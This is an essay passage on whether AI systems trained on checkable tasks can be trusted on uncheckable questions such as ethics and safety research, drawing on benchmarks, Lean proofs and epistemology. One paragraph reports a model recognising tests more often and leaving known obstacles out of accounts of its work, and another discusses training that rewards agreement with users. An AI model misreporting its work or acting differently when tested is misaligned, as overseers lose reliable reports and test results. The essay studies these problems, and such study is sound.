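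The text and scores that training relies on can also be wrong. Yudkowsky notes elsewhere in his list that human raters make predictable errors, which a system must learn in order to predict their scores perfectly.

The best defence of the argument is that premise 2 covers methods of forming beliefs as well as the beliefs themselves. If training on testable questions corrects a bad method, the system can use the corrected method on untestable ones. This repeats step 2 of the by-product argument, and it works only where both kinds of question require the same method.

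Others think good behaviour will extend further than abilities. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, also presents this view, and attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI systems. Supervisors can correct mistakes that reality does not, but only those they can recognise.

### Wei Dai's worry

The computer engineer Wei Dai has long worried that AI systems could become very good at science and engineering while remaining poor at philosophy. In posts from 2019, including *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, he pointed out that people do philosophy without understanding how they do it. Engineers can reward a system for writing code that runs, but they have no comparable test for answers about what is worth wanting. If AI speeds up progress only in subjects with such tests, people will gain powerful technologies without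 becoming wiser about how to use them.

One could reply, following Soares, that mathematics and programming give a system plenty of practice at looking for contradictions and following arguments, which is much of what philosophers do. This is a good reply for the deductive part of philosophy. But a system that starts from "only pleasure is good" and one that starts from "keeping promises is good in itself" can both reason perfectly and give opposite advice, and practice at mathematics doesn't favour either premise.

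Another reply is that language models are trained on a great deal of philosophy, but this training rewards them for predicting what philosophers say, whether or not the philosophers are right.

People could also postpone the philosophical questions. Soares recommends giving the first very powerful systems simple, limited goals and leaving what humanity values to a later process. He thinks deciding where to aim such a system is easier than aiming it at all. Postponement makes Dai's worry less urgent, but some of these questions can't wait. A government that decides how much risk to impose on future generations acts on an answer to a philosophical question, even if nobody has worked that answer out.

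### Where a computer or an experiment can check the answer

AI systems made great progress on checkable questions in 2026. In early December, djbinder (2026) reported in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems in mathematics in the previous few months. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians announced the next day that several checking programs had accepted it.

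People can accept this proof without trusting Claude, because the checking programs test for invalid steps in the same way no matter what the system that wrote the proof was trained to do.

Proofs without a formal check need more caution. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that in October OpenAI released results on 372 of the 4,000 open problems it had given its model, and that 42% of these results came with a complete Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) puts the number at 127, or 34%. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, notes that none of the three withdrawn papers had a Lean proof.

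Lean confirms that an argument proves a formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement means the same as the original problem. Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet done this for the October results. This check is usually much less work than checking a hundred-page proof.

Experiments can serve as the check instead. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight new AI research problems with scored outcomes. Each model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. Leading models' efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

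After the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky wrote that the methods behind it should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). His 2022 argument supports roughly the same conclusion.

### Where only experts can judge

Much AI safety research is about how systems that don't exist yet will behave, so nobody can test its conclusions now. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) separates safety problems that produce a number anyone can verify from harder ones, such as whether a technique will keep working on smarter models.

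*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell good safety research proposals from bad ones. Ten researchers scored 135 model-written proposals, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. Models had to predict which proposal in each pair the researcher preferred.

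The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the researchers' preferences, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The other 18, including models that led on other tests, did no better than could be explained by guessing.

Even the 60% is weak evidence of ability. Random guesses on 92 pairs would score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about 5 points, so we would expect the best of 19 models guessing independently to score about 60%. Fable 5's rise from 48% to 60% as it did more reasoning is better evidence that it had some skill. Baig and colleagues saw a similar rise when it scored proposals one at a time.

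Doing research is a broader test than choosing between proposals. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which agents worked for six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' original authors reviewed the results and rejected both. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Automated reviewers had already pointed out many of the faults, but the agents mostly added caveats and relied too much on the most lenient reviewer. Two papers are a very small sample, and the human reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work.

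*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by models with what researchers published in 2026. The models, which could draw on research up to 2025, anticipated the broad directions but were much worse at anticipating the specific approaches. The comparison measures how closely a proposal resembles later research, so an excellent idea that nobody pursued would score badly.

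### Other explanations for the gap

Noisy labels could make good judges look bad. Researchers' agreement with one another depended heavily on which judgements Baig and colleagues counted:

| Judgements about proposals on the same question | Agreement with other researchers |
|---|---|
| Before discussion, any confidence | 53% |
| After discussion, any confidence | 49% |
| After discussion, strong confidence | 68% |
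| After discussion, strong confidence, scores at least two points apart | 83% |

In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had simply misread the proposal. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations.

But noise can't explain most of the gap. Suppose that every pair has a right answer, and that the labels and the other researchers are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. If both are right 87% of the time, they agree on about 77% of pairs, because 0.87² + 0.13² is about 0.77. A perfect judge would then match 87% of the labels, and a judge who matched 60% would be right about 64% of the time. But if the researchers shared mistakes, their agreement would overstate their accuracy, and a model's correct answers could be marked wrong.

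The models may also have lacked context. The researchers had experience in the field, though they spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. Baig and colleagues showed the models examples of researchers' judgements, which helped only some models. Some models inferred crude rules from the examples, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

A more specific fault lowered Fable 5's score. The model was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. Its overall score therefore implies that it got only about 4 of the 18 pairs that shared a question right, far fewer than guessing would give. The instructions said not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, but models often did so anyway, and their accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points when Baig and colleagues removed the question. Training had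 probably rewarded the models for answering the question they were given, and they carried this habit into a task where it misled them.

Nobody had trained the models to judge safety proposals, and they might improve with training. This is compatible with Dai's worry, since he doubted that this kind of judgement would develop from training on other things. But choosing between safety proposals is not philosophy, so the test supports his worry only indirectly. The *TasteVal* results also show that models don't judge all research poorly. In that test the models learned from the outcome of each experiment, whereas in *TASTE* they had to judge a plan before anyone had tried it.

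### What it means that a system was trained for something else

Learning that a system was trained for something other than truth removes a reason to believe its answers but does not show that they are wrong. Suppose someone thinks a claim has a 30% chance of being true, and a model answers "true" when she asks about it. If the model answers "true" for 90% of true claims of this kind and 10% of false ones, she should raise her estimate to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%. Now suppose she learns that training rewarded agreement with users, and that the model answers "true" for 90% of her claims whether they are true or not. Her estimate should return to 30%. It should fall below 30% only if the model answers "true" more often for false claims than for true ones.

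A user who learns that a system's training didn't reward true answers to her question is like a man who learns that his clock has stopped, because she loses her reason to trust the answer. Some people treat any answer from a system trained on text or approval as probably false, which would be justified only if the training had favoured falsehood on the question. Training can also reward truth without aiming at it, as predicting text about chemistry does when most of the writers get it right. To decide how much to trust an answer, the user needs to know whether a system could have scored just as well in training while being wrong about questions like hers.

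### How far a track record reaches

If a system answers 300 checkable questions without a mistake, a user can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%, because a system with a 1% error rate would do this only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). This assumes that the user's next question comes from the same source as the 300. A question that nobody can check does not, so the 300 answers put no limit on the error rate for such questions unless the user has some further reason to connect them to the checkable ones.

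A user has reason to trust a system's answers to questions nobody can check if the same procedure also produces answers that have been tested, and a fault in it would have shown up in those. Deduction meets this condition, since a system that often drew invalid conclusions would have failed at mathematics. Moral premises don't, because a system could hold any moral view and still prove theorems.

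It helps to assess the parts of an answer separately. Suppose a model concludes that a tax is unjust. It may rely on a claim about who pays the tax, an inference from that claim, and the principle that people with equal incomes should pay equal amounts. The user can look up who pays, and the model's record in mathematics gives her some reason to trust the inference but none to accept the principle.

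OpenAI added a clarification to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". Success at hard problems may not even predict success at simple problems of another kind. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what a user wanted. This is one blogger's judgement, though he reports that most of the feedback he saw was negative.

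### Checking a mind from outside

People can't check all their own faculties at once without relying on them, as Plantinga pointed out, but they can check a machine more independently. They can compare its answers with measurements, ask thousands of copies the same question in different words, examine its internal activity, or retrain it and see what changes.

People who check a system's answers still have to use their own faculties to judge the results. But these faculties only need to be good enough to read an instrument or compare two answers, and the case for human reliability is strongest for tasks like these. Outside checks help much less in ethics, where people would have to compare the machine's answers with their own moral judgements, which are subject to Street's dilemma.

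Unlike a thermometer, a learned system can also respond to being tested. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, and was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its results may not show how it behaves elsewhere.

### Practical tests and their limits

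The by-product argument suggests several ways to find out whether a system's accuracy extends beyond what training rewarded.

#### Hold back questions that have answers

Engineers can leave a subject out of the tasks they reward, then test the system on it. If a model gets 90% of questions right in the rewarded subjects, 85% in similar ones and 60% in distant ones, a user has some idea of how quickly its accuracy falls as subjects become less similar. The pretraining text will have covered the omitted subject, so engineers also need questions whose answers nobody has published. The experiment with unpublished papers used such questions, and Sherburn keeps the *TasteVal* problems private for a similar reason.

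Testing a system on held-back subjects is limited because every question has to be checkable. Subjects with checkable answers also tend to have more reliable textbooks and clearer evidence, so a system could do well on all the held-back subjects and still do badly on questions that nobody can check.

#### Compare systems with different training

Suppose two systems are each right 80% of the time on questions with five possible answers. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong answers, they both give the right answer 64% of the time and the same wrong answer 1% of the time. When they agree, they are right more than 98% of the time.

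Now suppose that on 10% of questions both systems have learned the same falsehood from the same source, though each is still right 80% of the time overall. They agree on the right answer about 71% of the time and on a wrong one about 10% of the time, so when they agree, they are right only 87% of the time.

Most language models learn from much of the same text and from graders with similar opinions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Researchers can strengthen that evidence by training systems on different collections of text or with different rewards, but they can't remove a mistake that nearly everyone who writes about a subject has made. Disagreement is easier to interpret because when two systems give incompatible answers, at least one is wrong.

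#### Plant known falsehoods

Experimenters can put a fault in the information a system relies on and see whether the system detects it. In a test that Jack Clark describes, an agent has to work out how a sample of an unknown material conducts heat. It gets a computer simulation and the results of one experiment, and can design four more experiments. The simulation may leave out a physical effect, such as heat escaping through the sides of the sample. The agent has to report its estimates with 95% intervals and predict a measurement it can't make. When the simulation left out such an effect, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings.

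This tests the second claim in step 4, that a reasoner drops false beliefs when it meets evidence against them. It differs from implanting a false fact through training because the system can discover the fault by experiment. But experimenters can plant only errors they recognise. They can put an invalid step in a philosophical argument, but they can't plant a false answer to a question whose true answer nobody knows. A planted fault may also be easier to find than a natural one, especially if the system suspects a test.

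#### Reward calibration

Damani and colleagues found that rewarding a model for stating its confidence accurately can improve its calibration on tasks outside its training. A user can then give more weight to answers with higher stated confidence. On a question that nobody can check, a well-calibrated model would ideally report low confidence, which would at least warn the user not to rely on its answer.

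Calibration requires known outcomes, which these questions lack. If engineers use expert opinion instead, they train the model to predict the experts. Suppose 80% of experts accept a false answer, and the engineers score the model against the verdict of one expert chosen at random. Under the Brier score, a model that gives the false answer 80% confidence has an average penalty of 0.16, while a model that gives it 5% has an average penalty of 0.72. Training would therefore push the more accurate model towards the experts' mistake, and its stated confidence would then look well calibrated when checked against the same experts.
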